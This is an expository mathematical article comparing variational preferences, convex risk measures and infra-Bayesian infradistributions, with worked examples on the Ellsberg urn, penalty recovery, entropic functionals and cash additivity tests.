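# Variational preferences, convex risk measures and non-crisp infradistributions

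## Three names for a worst case with a penalty

Variational preferences, convex risk measures and infradistributions are nearly the same mathematical object, a rule that gives an uncertain payoff a single value when nobody knows the right probabilities. The rule takes the expected payoff under every candidate probability distribution, adds a fixed penalty that is larger for less plausible candidates, and keeps the smallest total. Economists use variational preferences to describe people who dislike unknown odds. Convex risk measures, used in mathematical finance, reverse the rule's sign to give the capital that a bank needs to hold against a position. Infradistributions are a somewhat wider class and come from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed as part of research on AI alignment.

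### A bet with unknown odds

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an undisclosed mix. Someone draws one ball. The three colours are the states, and a payoff function f assigns each state a bounded number, measured in utility, with higher numbers better. A bet on black has f = 1 if the ball is black and f = 0 otherwise. If the probabilities p were known, the standard value of the bet would be its expected utility E_p[f], the probability-weighted average of its payoffs.

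Daniel Ellsberg used this urn in 1961 to argue that people do not always behave as if they had such a p. Many prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, yet also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first preference requires p(red) > p(black), while the second requires p(black) > p(red), because yellow adds the same probability to both bets.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989 for a rule that permits both choices. The decision maker keeps a whole set C of probability distributions and values a payoff by its worst case:

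h(f) = min over p in C of E_p[f].

For the urn, C contains every distribution with p(red) = 1/3 and p(black) = b, where b is between 0 and 2/3. The bet on red is then worth 1/3 and the bet on black is worth 0, since there may be no black balls.

That is a severe verdict. It treats an urn without a single black ball exactly as seriously as an even mix, and it leaves the bet on black worthless at any stake. A penalty softens it. Suppose the decision maker regards the even mix, b = 1/3, as the most plausible and charges every other mix a penalty of 3(b − 1/3)². The value of a payoff is now the minimum over b of expected utility plus penalty. For the bet on black that means minimising b + 3(b − 1/3)², which happens at b = 1/6 and gives 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4. The same calculation for all four bets gives:

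| Bet, paying 1 | Even mix only | Worst case over C | Worst case with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 1/3 | 7/12 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The last two columns both reproduce Ellsberg's pattern, but they differ in how the value responds to the stake. Under the plain worst case, doubling a payoff doubles its value. With the penalty, a bet on black that pays 0.1 is worth 0.0325, close to its expected utility of 0.0333 under the even mix. A bet that pays 1 is worth 1/4, but one that pays 2 is worth only 1/3. Raising the stake further adds nothing, because the bet pays nothing if the urn has no black balls, and the total for that urn is always its penalty of 1/3. The penalised rule therefore behaves like expected utility for small bets and grows more cautious as more utility depends on the unknown mix.

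### Capital for a bank

The financial version began with the practical problem of how much capital a bank should hold against possible losses. The industry's standard answer is Value at Risk, the smallest amount of money that brings the probability of a shortfall down to some fixed level, such as 5 percent. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, Föllmer and Weber (2015) criticise it because it may penalise diversification and ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold. The problem with diversification arises, for example, with two independent positions that each lose 1 with probability 4 percent and otherwise break even. At the 5 percent level, neither needs capital on its own. Together they lose something with probability 7.84 percent, so the combined position needs capital of 1.

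Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, started from the other end. They listed four properties that a capital requirement ρ ought to have and called any measure with all four coherent. For positions f and f′, measured in money:

- Monotonicity: if f is at least as large as f′ in every state, then ρ(f) ≤ ρ(f′).
- Cash additivity: adding a sure amount c to the position lowers the requirement by c, so ρ(f + c) = ρ(f) − c.
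- Subadditivity: ρ(f + f′) ≤ ρ(f) + ρ(f′), so a merger of two positions never needs more capital than the two held apart.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(af) = aρ(f) for every a ≥ 0.

Cash additivity makes ρ an amount of money. A supervisor first decides which positions are acceptable, and ρ(f) is then the smallest sum that, added to f, makes it acceptable. Value at Risk meets every condition on the list except subadditivity.

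Positive homogeneity is the doubtful item. It implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable when a bank multiplies it by a million, which Föllmer and Weber call questionable from a financial point of view. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, and Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, independently proposed a weaker requirement, as did David Heath in 2000. They dropped homogeneity and subadditivity and asked only for convexity: for any weight w between 0 and 1,

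ρ(wf + (1 − w)f′) ≤ wρ(f) + (1 − w)ρ(f′).

A monotone, cash-additive and convex ρ is a convex risk measure. Mixing two positions still never gives a risk above the weighted average of their separate risks, but doubling a position can now more than double its risk. The change from coherent to convex measures also had a technical reason, which is that a bank may be able to hedge a position by trading, and the capital it needs then depends on which trades are available. If the market limits the size of those trades, a coherent measure is no longer coherent once it accounts for hedging, though it is still convex.

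Neither definition mentions a probability distribution. But under mild continuity conditions, every convex risk measure is the largest value, over probability distributions, of expected loss minus a penalty that depends on the distribution. In the coherent case each penalty is either zero or infinite, so only the distributions with zero penalty matter, and they form a set like C for the urn.

### Choice when the odds are ambiguous

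Economists came to the object by asking which patterns of choice it describes. Siniscalchi lists multiple priors, relative entropy and variational methods among the models that theorists developed to accommodate choices like Ellsberg's. The variational model is due to Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*. Their decision maker ranks acts. An act assigns a consequence to every state, and the consequences can themselves be lotteries with known odds, so that it makes sense to mix two acts state by state. An act f is at least as good as another exactly when it has at least as high a value of

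V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) },

where u is a utility function on consequences and c, the ambiguity index, is the penalty. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014), in *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, set out the conditions on c: it is convex and lower semicontinuous (it never jumps upward in the limit), it takes values from zero to infinity, and its minimum is zero.

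A ranking of acts satisfies five axioms exactly when it is given by this formula. Three are routine: the ranking is complete, transitive and not trivial; an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall; and small changes in a mixture do not make preferences jump. Under the fourth, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. In the penalised urn, the bets on black and on yellow are worth 1/4 each. An even mixture hedges between them by paying 1/2 on both colours, and it is worth 1/3 because the unknown proportion no longer matters.

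The fifth axiom separates variational preferences from their neighbours. Expected utility requires independence, which means that if f is at least as good as f′, mixing both with any third act in the same proportion preserves their order. Ellsberg's subjects violate this when yellow enters both bets. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept independence only for mixtures with constant acts, whose payoff is the same in every state. Maccheroni and colleagues weakened it further. Under their version, replacing one constant act with another in both mixtures cannot reverse a preference if its weight stays the same, but changing the weight can. In the urn example, a bet paying 1 on black is worth 1/4 and beats a sure 0.2. When both payoffs are doubled, the bet is worth 1/3 and loses to the sure 0.4. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms rule out this reversal, which variational preferences allow.

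A second motive came from robust control, where Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent had studied policy makers who distrust their own economic model and guard against others near it. The penalty on these other models is proportional to relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Macroeconomists widely used these preferences, called multiplier preferences, and the 2006 axioms gave them a foundation in choice behaviour. The size of c means nothing by itself, because u is free up to scale. If u is multiplied by ten, c must also be multiplied by ten to represent the same preferences.

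### Learning when the truth is outside the hypotheses

The third theory, as nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes it, concerns reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) in the nonrealizable setting, where the true environment need not be among the agent's hypotheses. Guarantees for a Bayesian learner usually assume that one of its hypotheses is exactly right, which is implausible for an agent much smaller than the world it lives in. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial. For example, "one third of the balls are red" specifies something about the urn and leaves the rest open, and the agent prepares for the worst case consistent with it.

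Appel, who writes as Diffractor, and Kosoy published the basic theory in 2020. They define an infradistribution in two equivalent ways, as a set and as a functional. In its functional form, after an early extension, it is a map h from bounded continuous payoff functions to real numbers with these properties:

1. It is monotone: if f ≥ f′ in every state, then h(f) ≥ h(f′).
2. It is concave: h(wf + (1 − w)f′) ≥ wh(f) + (1 − w)h(f′) for weights w between 0 and 1.
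3. It satisfies h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.
4. It is Lipschitz: for some constant L, changing a payoff by at most d in every state changes h by at most Ld.
5. It has compact almost-support: for every ε > 0 there is a compact set of states outside which a change of at most d in the payoff moves h by at most εd.

The last condition keeps the worst case from escaping to infinity, just as a probability distribution on the real line has to tail off at both ends. It always holds when there are finitely many states. Appel and Kosoy's first version allowed only payoffs between 0 and 1 on a compact space, and some results depend on which version is used.

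In its set form, an infradistribution consists of pairs (m, b), which infra-Bayesian texts call a-measures, where m is a nonnegative measure on the states and b ≥ 0 is a constant. The value of f under a pair is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f with respect to m, and h(f) is the lowest such value over all the pairs. The total mass of m, written λ, does not have to be 1. The constant b appears in the formula where the penalty does, but Appel and Kosoy introduced it to account for the utility at stake in states that an observation has ruled out.

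The list does not include cash additivity. The third condition fixes only the values of the sure payoffs 0 and 1, so an infradistribution may value a sure 1/2 at more than 1/2. If h does satisfy h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every constant c, all the pairs that matter have λ = 1, and condition 4 holds with L = 1. If in addition h(af) = ah(f) for every a ≥ 0, those pairs also have b = 0, and h is the plain worst case over a set of probability distributions. Appel and Kosoy call such an infradistribution crisp. With finitely many states, the crisp infradistributions are Gilboa and Schmeidler's functionals and, apart from the sign, the coherent risk measures. The cash-additive infradistributions correspond in the same way to variational preferences and to convex risk measures with ρ(0) = 0. The penalised urn is cash additive but not crisp.

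### Signs and vocabulary

The concave expectation functional h, for which higher is better, serves here as the common form, and the risk measure is its negative:

ρ(f) = −h(f).

The bet on black has h = 1/4 and hence ρ = −1/4. If the payoffs were money, its holder could withdraw 1/4 and still have an acceptable position. The change of sign turns concave into convex, superadditive into subadditive, and the minimum of expected payoff plus penalty into the maximum of expected loss minus penalty. The penalty function does not change sign. In some of the literature on risk, the variable stands for a loss or a cost instead of a gain, which also reverses the sign of the argument.

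The units also differ, since a risk measure usually takes money and h takes utility. Föllmer and Weber connect the two by replacing the expectation in expected utility with −ρ, which gives −ρ(u(f)). The curvature of u then captures aversion to known risks, and ρ captures aversion to not knowing the model.

| Term used here | Economics | Mathematical finance | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|---|
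| payoff function f | utility of an act, u(f) | financial position X | function f |
| functional h | V, the variational utility | −ρ | infradistribution h |
| penalty α | ambiguity index c(p) | penalty function α(Q) | smallest b paired with a measure |
| pair (m, b) | prior p with its index c(p) | model Q with its penalty α(Q) | a-measure |
| cash additivity | weak C-independence, as an axiom on choices | cash invariance, translation invariance | C-additivity |
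| concavity of h | uncertainty aversion | convexity of ρ | concavity |
| h(0) = 0 | grounded index, with minimum zero | normalised risk measure | half of normalisation |
| worst case over a set of probabilities | multiple priors, maxmin expected utility | coherent risk measure | crisp infradistribution |
| entropic functional | multiplier preference | entropic risk measure | no separate name |
| whoever picks the worst case | nature | no separate name | Murphy |

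### What a user needs to know

A user given such a functional has to find a penalty that represents it and establish whether that penalty is unique. They then have to determine whether the functional is cash additive and which class it belongs to, since many theorems hold for one class but fail for another. A user designing a functional has to decide where the penalty should come from and what its size means. If several experts or trading desks each supply a functional, someone has to combine them.

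All three theories are harder to apply when decisions unfold over time. An observation rules out some states, and the user must decide whether payoffs in those states still count. A plan that runs over several periods needs a value today that is consistent with its later values. A learner has to find a good policy from data, using either a convex risk measure as its objective or hypotheses that only restrict how the environment can behave. Before trying to prove a new result about infradistributions, it is worth checking whether economists or financial mathematicians have already proved it, which requires knowing where the three theories agree and where they differ.

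## Finding the penalty behind a functional

A user may have a functional h only as a formula, or as a program that returns a value for each payoff function. Comparing h with ordinary expectations recovers its penalty. If a nonnegative measure m belongs to the worst-case formula with the constant b, then h(f) can never exceed m(f) + b, so b has to be at least h(f) − m(f) for every payoff function f. The smallest constant that meets all these demands is

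α(m) = sup over f of { h(f) − m(f) },

where the supremum (sup) is the least upper bound. In the other direction,

h(f) = min over m of { m(f) + α(m) }.

Measures with an infinite penalty never affect the minimum. The remaining measures form the domain of α.

### The procedure on the urn

In the penalised urn, the unknown mix matters only through the difference s between the payoff on black and the payoff on yellow. A payoff of s on black and nothing elsewhere has the value s/3 − s²/12 for s between −2 and 2, which gives 1/4 at s = 1. To find the penalty on the distribution with p(red) = 1/3 and p(black) = b, subtract the expected payoff bs and maximise

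s/3 − s²/12 − bs.

The maximum lies at s = 6(1/3 − b) and equals 3(1/3 − b)², which is the penalty that the urn started with.

Most other measures can be ruled out without any optimisation. If a distribution has p(red) = 0.4, a loss of t on red has an expected payoff of −0.4t but a value of −t/3 under h. The difference, t/15, grows without limit as t grows, so the penalty is infinite. The penalty is also infinite for any measure m that puts negative mass on some state, because increasing the prize on that state lowers m(f) without limit, while monotonicity keeps h(f) at or above zero. Cash additivity has already excluded every measure whose mass differs from 1.

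With finitely many states, there is a shortcut wherever h is differentiable. The partial derivatives of h at f are the masses that the worst-case measure m for f gives to each state, and the penalty of m is h(f) − m(f). In the urn example, the derivative of s/3 − s²/12 at s = 1 is 1/6, which is the worst-case share of black balls for a bet of 1. Its penalty is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. Repeating this for other payoffs gives α at other measures.

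A bank supervisor may have a list of acceptable positions instead of a formula for h. If h is cash additive, subtracting h(f) from f leaves a position worth zero, which is barely acceptable. The penalty on m is then the largest expected loss under m of any acceptable position. *Monetary Utility Functions on $C_b(X)$ Spaces* (Delbaen, 2022) defines the penalty this way. In the urn example, a position that pays 2 on black, less a sure 1/3, has value zero. If the urn has no black balls, the position loses 1/3, which is the penalty on that mix.

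### Why the round trip is exact

The formula for α is an instance of convex conjugation, also known as the Legendre–Fenchel transform. The conjugate of a convex function F is F*(m) = sup over f of { m(f) − F(f) }, and setting F(f) = −h(−f) gives α. By the definition of α, h(f) ≤ m(f) + α(m) for every m. It remains to prove that, for each f, the right-hand side can be made equal to h(f), or arbitrarily close to it, by choosing m.

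Because h is concave, the region on or below its graph is convex, and if h is continuous the region is also closed. For any payoff function f₀ and any number v slightly above h(f₀), the point (f₀, v) lies outside the region. The separating hyperplane theorem, a form of the Hahn–Banach theorem, then gives a flat surface that passes between the point and the region. The surface cannot be vertical, since h has a finite value at f₀. It is therefore the graph of a function m(f) + b, where m is linear, and monotonicity of h makes m nonnegative. The surface lies above h everywhere, so b ≥ α(m). At f₀ it lies below v, so m(f₀) + α(m) < v. Since v can be as close to h(f₀) as we like, the lowest value of m(f₀) + α(m) is h(f₀).

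Recovering a penalty from the functional it generates gives back the original penalty only if the original is convex and lower semicontinuous. Suppose an economist gives two models p and q a penalty of zero and excludes all others. The functional is then the smaller of the two expectations. The recovered penalty α is zero at p, q and every mixture of them, because the expectation under a mixture is never below the smaller of the two. In general, α is the smallest penalty that generates h. Two people with different penalties may therefore be using the same functional, and computing α from each penalty shows whether they are.

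Appel and Kosoy obtain the infra-Bayesian set from the functional by taking all pairs (m, b) with b ≥ α(m), which is the region on or above the graph of α. Including the pairs strictly above the graph does not change the minimum, since a larger constant never lowers it. For a given measure m, the smallest b is α(m), which is the penalty of the other two theories. Delbaen also uses this set for cash-additive functionals, under its standard name, the epigraph. The normalisation condition h(0) = 0 means that the lowest penalty is zero, and h(1) = 1 means that the lowest value of λ + b is 1.

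### The entropic functional

The entropic functional has a closed formula in both directions. Let P be a reference distribution and θ > 0 a parameter, so that h(f) = −(1/θ) ln E_P[exp(−θf)]. With two equally likely states, θ = 1 and f = (0, 1), the value is

h(f) = −ln((1 + e⁻¹)/2) = 0.3799.

To find the penalty, consider a distribution that gives the second state probability p. Cash additivity lets us set the payoff in the first state to zero, so only the payoff x in the second state remains, and the expression to maximise is

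−ln((1 + e⁻ˣ)/2) − px.

Setting the derivative to zero gives x = ln((1 − p)/p), and substituting this back gives

α(p) = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

That is the relative entropy of (1 − p, p) with respect to (1/2, 1/2). To recover the functional's value from the penalty, we minimise p + α(p). The minimum is at p = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.2689, so the worst-case distribution is approximately (0.731, 0.269).

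| Probability of the second state | Expected payoff | Relative entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0.5000 |
| 0.4 | 0.4000 | 0.0201 | 0.4201 |
| 0.2689 | 0.2689 | 0.1109 | 0.3799 |
| 0.1 | 0.1000 | 0.3681 | 0.4681 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6931 | 0.6931 |

(The entries in the third row add up to 0.3799 before rounding.)

The calculation works on any state space. Let p_f be the distribution whose density with respect to P is proportional to exp(−θf), and write KL(q‖P) for the relative entropy of q with respect to P. Expanding the logarithms gives, for every distribution q with finite relative entropy,

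E_q[f] + (1/θ) KL(q‖P) = h(f) + (1/θ) KL(q‖p_f).

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments coincide. The left-hand side is therefore minimized only at q = p_f, where it equals h(f). At any other q, it exceeds h(f) by the relative entropy of q with respect to p_f. In the table, the reference distribution gives a total of 0.5, which exceeds the minimum by 0.1201, the relative entropy of the reference distribution with respect to (0.731, 0.269).

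### Infinitely many states

With finitely many states, a monotone concave functional with finite values is automatically continuous, and some measure attains the minimum. With infinitely many states, the theorems differ in which payoff functions they allow, what continuity they require and what counts as a measure.

The result with the weakest assumptions covers the largest class of payoffs, the bounded measurable functions, which include a bet on any event. Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi (2015) begin with this result for convex functionals in *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures*. After a change of sign, every monotone concave h with finite values on these payoffs is a minimum over m of m(f) + α(m), without any continuity condition. The proof uses the Hahn–Banach theorem to find a linear functional that is at least as large as the slope of h at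 f in every direction. This functional is the worst-case measure for f.

The measures in this result need only be finitely additive, meaning that the masses of two disjoint sets add up but those of an infinite sequence of disjoint sets may not. For example, let the states be the natural numbers and let h(f) be the greatest lower bound (infimum, or inf) of f, which is the value for someone who knows nothing about the state. The payoff f(n) = 1/n has h(f) = 0, but every ordinary probability distribution gives it a positive expected payoff, so none of them attains the minimum. The measures that do attain it have total mass 1 but give zero mass to every finite set of numbers. Cheridito and colleagues use the mirror image of this functional as an example. The minimum in the variational formula of Maccheroni and colleagues can also involve such measures, unless a further axiom excludes them.

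Most users want countably additive measures, the ordinary ones of probability theory. Föllmer and Schied obtained a representation in terms of probability measures by extending the theorem for coherent risk measures. Later work restricts the payoffs to bounded continuous functions on a Polish space (one that admits a complete metric and has a countable dense subset, such as the real line or the natural numbers). Nendel (2022) explains in *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on $C_b$* that, in this setting, a monotone concave h is an infimum over countably additive measures exactly when h(fₙ) tends to h(f) for every sequence of payoffs that decreases pointwise to f. This equivalence was an open question for almost a decade until a series of papers settled it. Delbaen gives a separate proof for the cash-additive case.

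Continuity of the payoffs matters here, because the values of h on continuous payoffs may not determine its value for a bet on an arbitrary event. Delbaen compares two functionals on the interval from 0 to 1. The first is the infimum of f, and the second ignores the values of f on topologically negligible sets, such as the rational numbers. They agree on every continuous payoff, and both pass the test with decreasing sequences. But a bet that pays 1 if the state is irrational and 0 otherwise is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second, and representing the second on all measurable payoffs requires measures that are only finitely additive.

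If we also require h(fₙ) to tend to h(f) when the payoffs fₙ increase to f, then a countably additive measure attains the minimum. Nendel gives an equivalent test. For every bound r and every ε > 0, there must be a compact set C and a constant M such that the values of any two payoffs of size at most r differ by at most ε plus M times the largest difference between the payoffs on C. Two such payoffs that agree on C therefore have values within ε of each other.

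Cheridito and colleagues use an easily checked tightness condition for cash-additive functionals on bounded measurable payoffs. For every amount M, there must be a sequence of compact sets such that the value of a payoff equal to M on the nth set and zero outside it tends to M as n grows. They describe this condition as slightly weaker than the tightness condition used earlier for convex risk measures.

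"Continuity from above" and "continuity from below" swap meanings between h(f) and the convex functional −h(−f), which matters when comparing these papers. The table below therefore states whether the payoffs increase or decrease, with h as the functional.

| Payoff functions | Condition on a monotone concave h | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded measurable | Finite values | Minimum over finitely additive measures |
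| Bounded continuous, Polish space | Continuous along decreasing sequences | Infimum over countably additive measures |
| Bounded continuous, Polish space | Continuous along increasing sequences | Minimum over countably additive measures |
| Bounded continuous, Polish space | Lipschitz with compact almost-support | Minimum over countably additive measures, all from one relatively compact set |

### A convex risk measure that is not an infradistribution

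The last row of the table lists Appel and Kosoy's conditions. They are stricter than the conditions in the row above, and they exclude a commonly used functional that those conditions allow.

Let the states be the natural numbers, with reference probabilities P(n) = 2⁻ⁿ, and let h be the entropic functional with θ = 1. It is monotone, concave, cash additive and Lipschitz with constant 1, and −h is a convex risk measure. The compact sets of natural numbers are the finite ones, so compact almost-support requires, for every ε > 0, a finite set C such that, for every K > 0, lowering a payoff by at most K outside C never lowers its value by more than εK.

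Take C = {1, ..., 10}. The states outside C have total probability 1/1024. Start from a payoff of zero and lower it by K outside C. The value falls by ln(1 + (eᴷ − 1)/1024):

| K | Fall in h | Fall divided by K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| 10 | 3.11 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 93.07 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 993.07 | 0.99 |

For large K the fall is almost K − 6.93. With a larger finite set C, the same thing happens at larger K. In general, the fall approaches K − ln(1/q), where q is the reference probability outside C. Every natural number has positive probability, so q is positive for every finite C. The ratio in the last column therefore always tends to 1 as K grows, and no finite set works for any ε below 1.

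The trouble comes from the size of the penalty relative to the loss. Moving all the probability outside {1, ..., 10} incurs a relative entropy penalty of at least ln 1024 = 6.93, which is large compared with a loss of 1 but negligible compared with a loss of 1,000.

To see what compact almost-support requires of the penalty in general, suppose h has it and let m be any measure with a finite penalty. Let g be a continuous function with values between 0 and 1 that vanishes on C. A loss of t times g lowers h by at most εt, so

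−εt ≤ h(−tg) ≤ −t m(g) + α(m).

Dividing by t gives m(g) ≤ ε + α(m)/t. As t grows, the penalty term goes to zero, leaving m(g) ≤ ε. Since g can be close to 1 nearly everywhere outside C, the mass of m outside C is at most ε. The same C works for every measure with a finite penalty, however large. The Lipschitz condition bounds the total mass of these measures by a similar argument. According to a standard criterion stated in *Semistatic robust utility indifference valuation and robust integral functionals* (2024), a set of measures on a Polish space is relatively compact exactly when the measures have bounded total mass and, for each ε, a common compact set outside which each has mass at most ε. Appel and Kosoy's two conditions therefore make the whole domain of α relatively compact.

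The usual condition in finance lets C depend on the size of the payoff. If t cannot exceed some bound M, the argument only gives m(g) ≤ (δ + α(m))/M, where δ is a small error. This bound is useful only for measures whose penalty is small compared with M. The condition makes each level set (the measures with a penalty of at most some fixed k) compact, but not necessarily the whole domain. In the entropic example, the distribution that puts all its mass on the number n has penalty n ln 2. The level set with k = 10 contains these distributions only for n up to 14, but the domain contains them for every n, and no finite set contains most of the mass of every one of them.

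This gap does not arise for coherent risk measures, because the domain of the penalty is a single level set. It also does not arise on a compact state space, where C can be the whole space.

A user who wants an entropic penalty and also needs the infra-Bayesian theorems can allow only distributions q whose density q(n)/P(n) is at most some constant k, and keep relative entropy as the penalty on those. The mass outside C is then at most k times its reference probability, so compact almost-support holds. If the highest and lowest payoffs differ by at most r, the worst-case density never exceeds eʳ, so setting k = eʳ leaves the value unchanged. For payoffs between 0 and 1, k = 2.72 is enough.

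Larger classes of payoffs restrict the domain further. Suppose h must be finite for every continuous payoff, including unbounded ones. Delbaen (2022), in *Convex Increasing Functionals on $C_b(X)$ Spaces*, shows that a monotone functional of this type, convex in his sign convention, depends only on the payoff's values on one compact set, which supports all the measures in its representation. Compact almost-support lies between this and the usual condition, since it allows a little mass outside every compact set but fixes the amount in advance.

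### Payoffs between 0 and 1

Appel and Kosoy's first version of the theory restricts payoffs to between 0 and 1, so the original penalty may not be recoverable from h. In the urn, the difference s between the payoffs on black and yellow then lies between −1 and 1. The penalty recovered for the mix without black balls is the maximum of s/3 − s²/12 over that range, which is 1/4 instead of 1/3. Both penalties give the same value to every payoff between 0 and 1.

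It also allows signed measures, which put negative mass on some states. For a fair coin, h(f) = (f₁ + f₂)/2. If payoffs can be arbitrarily large, the only measure with a finite penalty is (1/2, 1/2). If they lie between 0 and 1, the supremum that defines α is finite for every signed measure. At m = (−1/2, 1/2) it equals 1, and the pair (m, 1) gives f the value 1 − f₁/2 + f₂/2. This is at least h(f) as long as f₁ ≤ 1, so the pair lies on or above the graph of α. If payoffs of 2 are possible, the value can fall below h(f), and the pair is excluded.

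Appel and Kosoy wanted the set to contain every pair that can be added without changing h, so that each functional would correspond to exactly one set. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this set must include pairs (m, b) in which m is a signed measure. They allowed such a pair whenever b is at least the total negative mass of m, so m(f) + b is nonnegative for every allowed payoff f.

Restricting the pairs to nonnegative measures would have been untidy, because even explaining why a nonnegative pair is redundant can require a signed one. For example, the measure (0, 1/2) with the constant 1/2 is redundant because it never gives a payoff between 0 and 1 a lower value than the coin does, but it differs from the coin's pair by the signed measure (−1/2, 0) with the constant 1/2. Appel and Kosoy did require nonnegative measures for the minimal pairs, the ones that remain after all such redundant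 pairs are removed.

Extending the theory to all bounded continuous payoffs made the signed pairs unnecessary. The only pairs whose value is nonnegative for every such payoff consist of the zero measure and a constant b ≥ 0, so the only way to change a pair without lowering its value on any payoff is to increase its constant.

### When no measure attains the minimum

The functional for total ignorance about a natural number, discussed earlier, has no ordinary worst-case distribution because the near-worst cases occur at ever larger numbers. A minimum can also fail to exist with finitely many states, because the graph of a concave function can become vertical at the edge of its domain.

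In *On Concave Functions over Lotteries* (2023), Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine found this problem in several published theorems. Fabio Maccheroni (2002) and Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica (2019) had claimed or implied that a continuous concave function of a lottery is a minimum of affine functions, which are linear functions plus a constant. Mark Machina (1984) had stated the corresponding claim for convex functions and maxima. In this setting the lottery is the variable and the affine functions are expected utilities, which reverses the roles but leaves the geometry the same.

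Their counterexample needs only three outcomes, two of which have probabilities p and q. The third outcome, at p = q = 0, is the best and has utility 0. The utility function is defined using a circle tangent to both axes. The points of tangency divide the circle into two arcs, and the arc farther from the origin is the set of lotteries with utility −1. Utility falls in proportion to distance along each ray from the origin. This function is continuous and concave, but any affine function that never falls below it is strictly above it at the points of tangency. As such affine functions get arbitrarily close to it there, their slopes grow without bound.

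Corrao and colleagues also give the correct conditions. A function of lotteries is an infimum of expected utilities exactly when it is concave and upper semicontinuous. It is a minimum of expected utilities exactly when it has a supporting affine function at every lottery, meaning an affine function that is nowhere below the original function and equals it at that lottery.

A functional h with finite values on all bounded payoffs has no such edge, because one can move a little in every direction from any payoff, and concavity keeps the slopes finite. Restricting payoffs to values between 0 and 1 brings the edge back. For example, take a single state, so that a payoff is a number f, and let h(f) = √f. This functional is monotone, concave and uniformly continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, and it is an infradistribution in Appel and Kosoy's first version. Its tangent at a point t > 0 is the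 pair with mass 1/(2√t) and constant √t/2. As t falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the mass rises from 5 to 50 and the constant falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The value of the payoff 0 is the infimum of these constants, which is 0, but no pair attains it. A pair with mass λ and constant 0 would need λf ≥ √f for every payoff f, and this fails for every f between 0 and 1/λ².

Appel and Kosoy called an infradistribution bounded if it is also Lipschitz, which caps the masses and excludes this example. Their later definition requires the Lipschitz condition. Without it, the infimum formula still gives the right value for every payoff, but an algorithm that searches for the worst-case measure will produce larger and larger masses at f = 0 without converging.

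## Testing for cash additivity and classifying the functional

An infradistribution h is cash additive, and its negative is a convex risk measure, when every measure with a finite penalty has total mass λ = 1. A user can often check this without computing penalties, by looking at how h values sure payoffs.

### Sure gains and sure losses

An infradistribution on bounded continuous payoffs is cash additive exactly when h(c) = c for every real number c. One direction is immediate, because cash additivity gives h(c) = h(0) + c = c. For the other, take any pair (m, b) in the infradistribution. A sure payoff c has the value λc + b under this pair, and h(c) is the lowest such value over all pairs, so

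λc + b ≥ c for every real c.

If λ is below 1, a large enough gain violates this inequality for any finite b. With λ = 0.9 and b = 0.5, for example, the left-hand side at c = 10 is only 9.5. If λ is above 1, a large enough loss violates it for any finite b. With λ = 1.1 and b = 0.5, the left-hand side at c = −10 is −10.5. So λ must be 1, which means that adding c to a payoff in every state adds exactly c to its value under each pair, and therefore to the minimum.

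As the constant c tends to infinity, h(c)/c tends to the infimum of the masses of the measures with finite penalty. As c tends to minus infinity, the ratio tends to the largest mass, which is also the Lipschitz constant of h. The functional is cash additive if both limits are 1.

A program can evaluate h at only finitely many payoffs, but because h is concave, those values constrain h at other payoffs. If h(R) = R and h(−R) = −R for some R > 0, then h(c) = c for every c in between, because a concave function that meets a straight line at three points coincides with it between the outer two. The inequality above also gives |λ − 1| ≤ b/R. If R = 1,000, a measure with a penalty of 1 has mass between 0.999 and 1.001.

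### Where the test fails

Appel and Kosoy's first version of the theory allows only payoffs between 0 and 1, so c must lie in that range too. The inequality λc + b ≥ c is linear in c, so it holds on the whole interval if it holds at both ends. At c = 0 it requires b ≥ 0, and at c = 1 it requires λ + b ≥ 1. Both conditions hold for λ = 1/2 and b = 1/2, and also for λ = 50 and b = 0. A functional can therefore value every sure payoff correctly without being cash additive.

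With two states, the geometric mean h(f) = √(f₁f₂) is monotone and concave and values a sure c at c, but it is not cash-additive. The payoff (0, 0.5) has value 0, so a cash-additive functional would value (0.5, 1) at 0.5, whereas h values it at 0.707. Adding the same amount to both options can therefore reverse a choice. Under h, a sure 0.1 is preferred to (0, 0.5), but when both options pay 0.5 more, (0.5, 1) is preferred to the sure 0.6.

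To find the pairs with b = 0, we need masses λ₁ and λ₂ such that λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ ≥ √(f₁f₂) for every payoff. The arithmetic mean of two nonnegative numbers is never below their geometric mean, so

λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ ≥ 2√(λ₁λ₂) · √(f₁f₂),

with equality when λ₁f₁ = λ₂f₂. The pair is therefore valid exactly when λ₁λ₂ ≥ 1/4. These pairs are enough to generate h. If both payoffs are positive, the masses ½√(f₂/f₁) and ½√(f₁/f₂) attain the minimum:

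| Payoff | Value | Worst-case measure | Scale λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.707 | (0.707, 0.354) | 1.061 |
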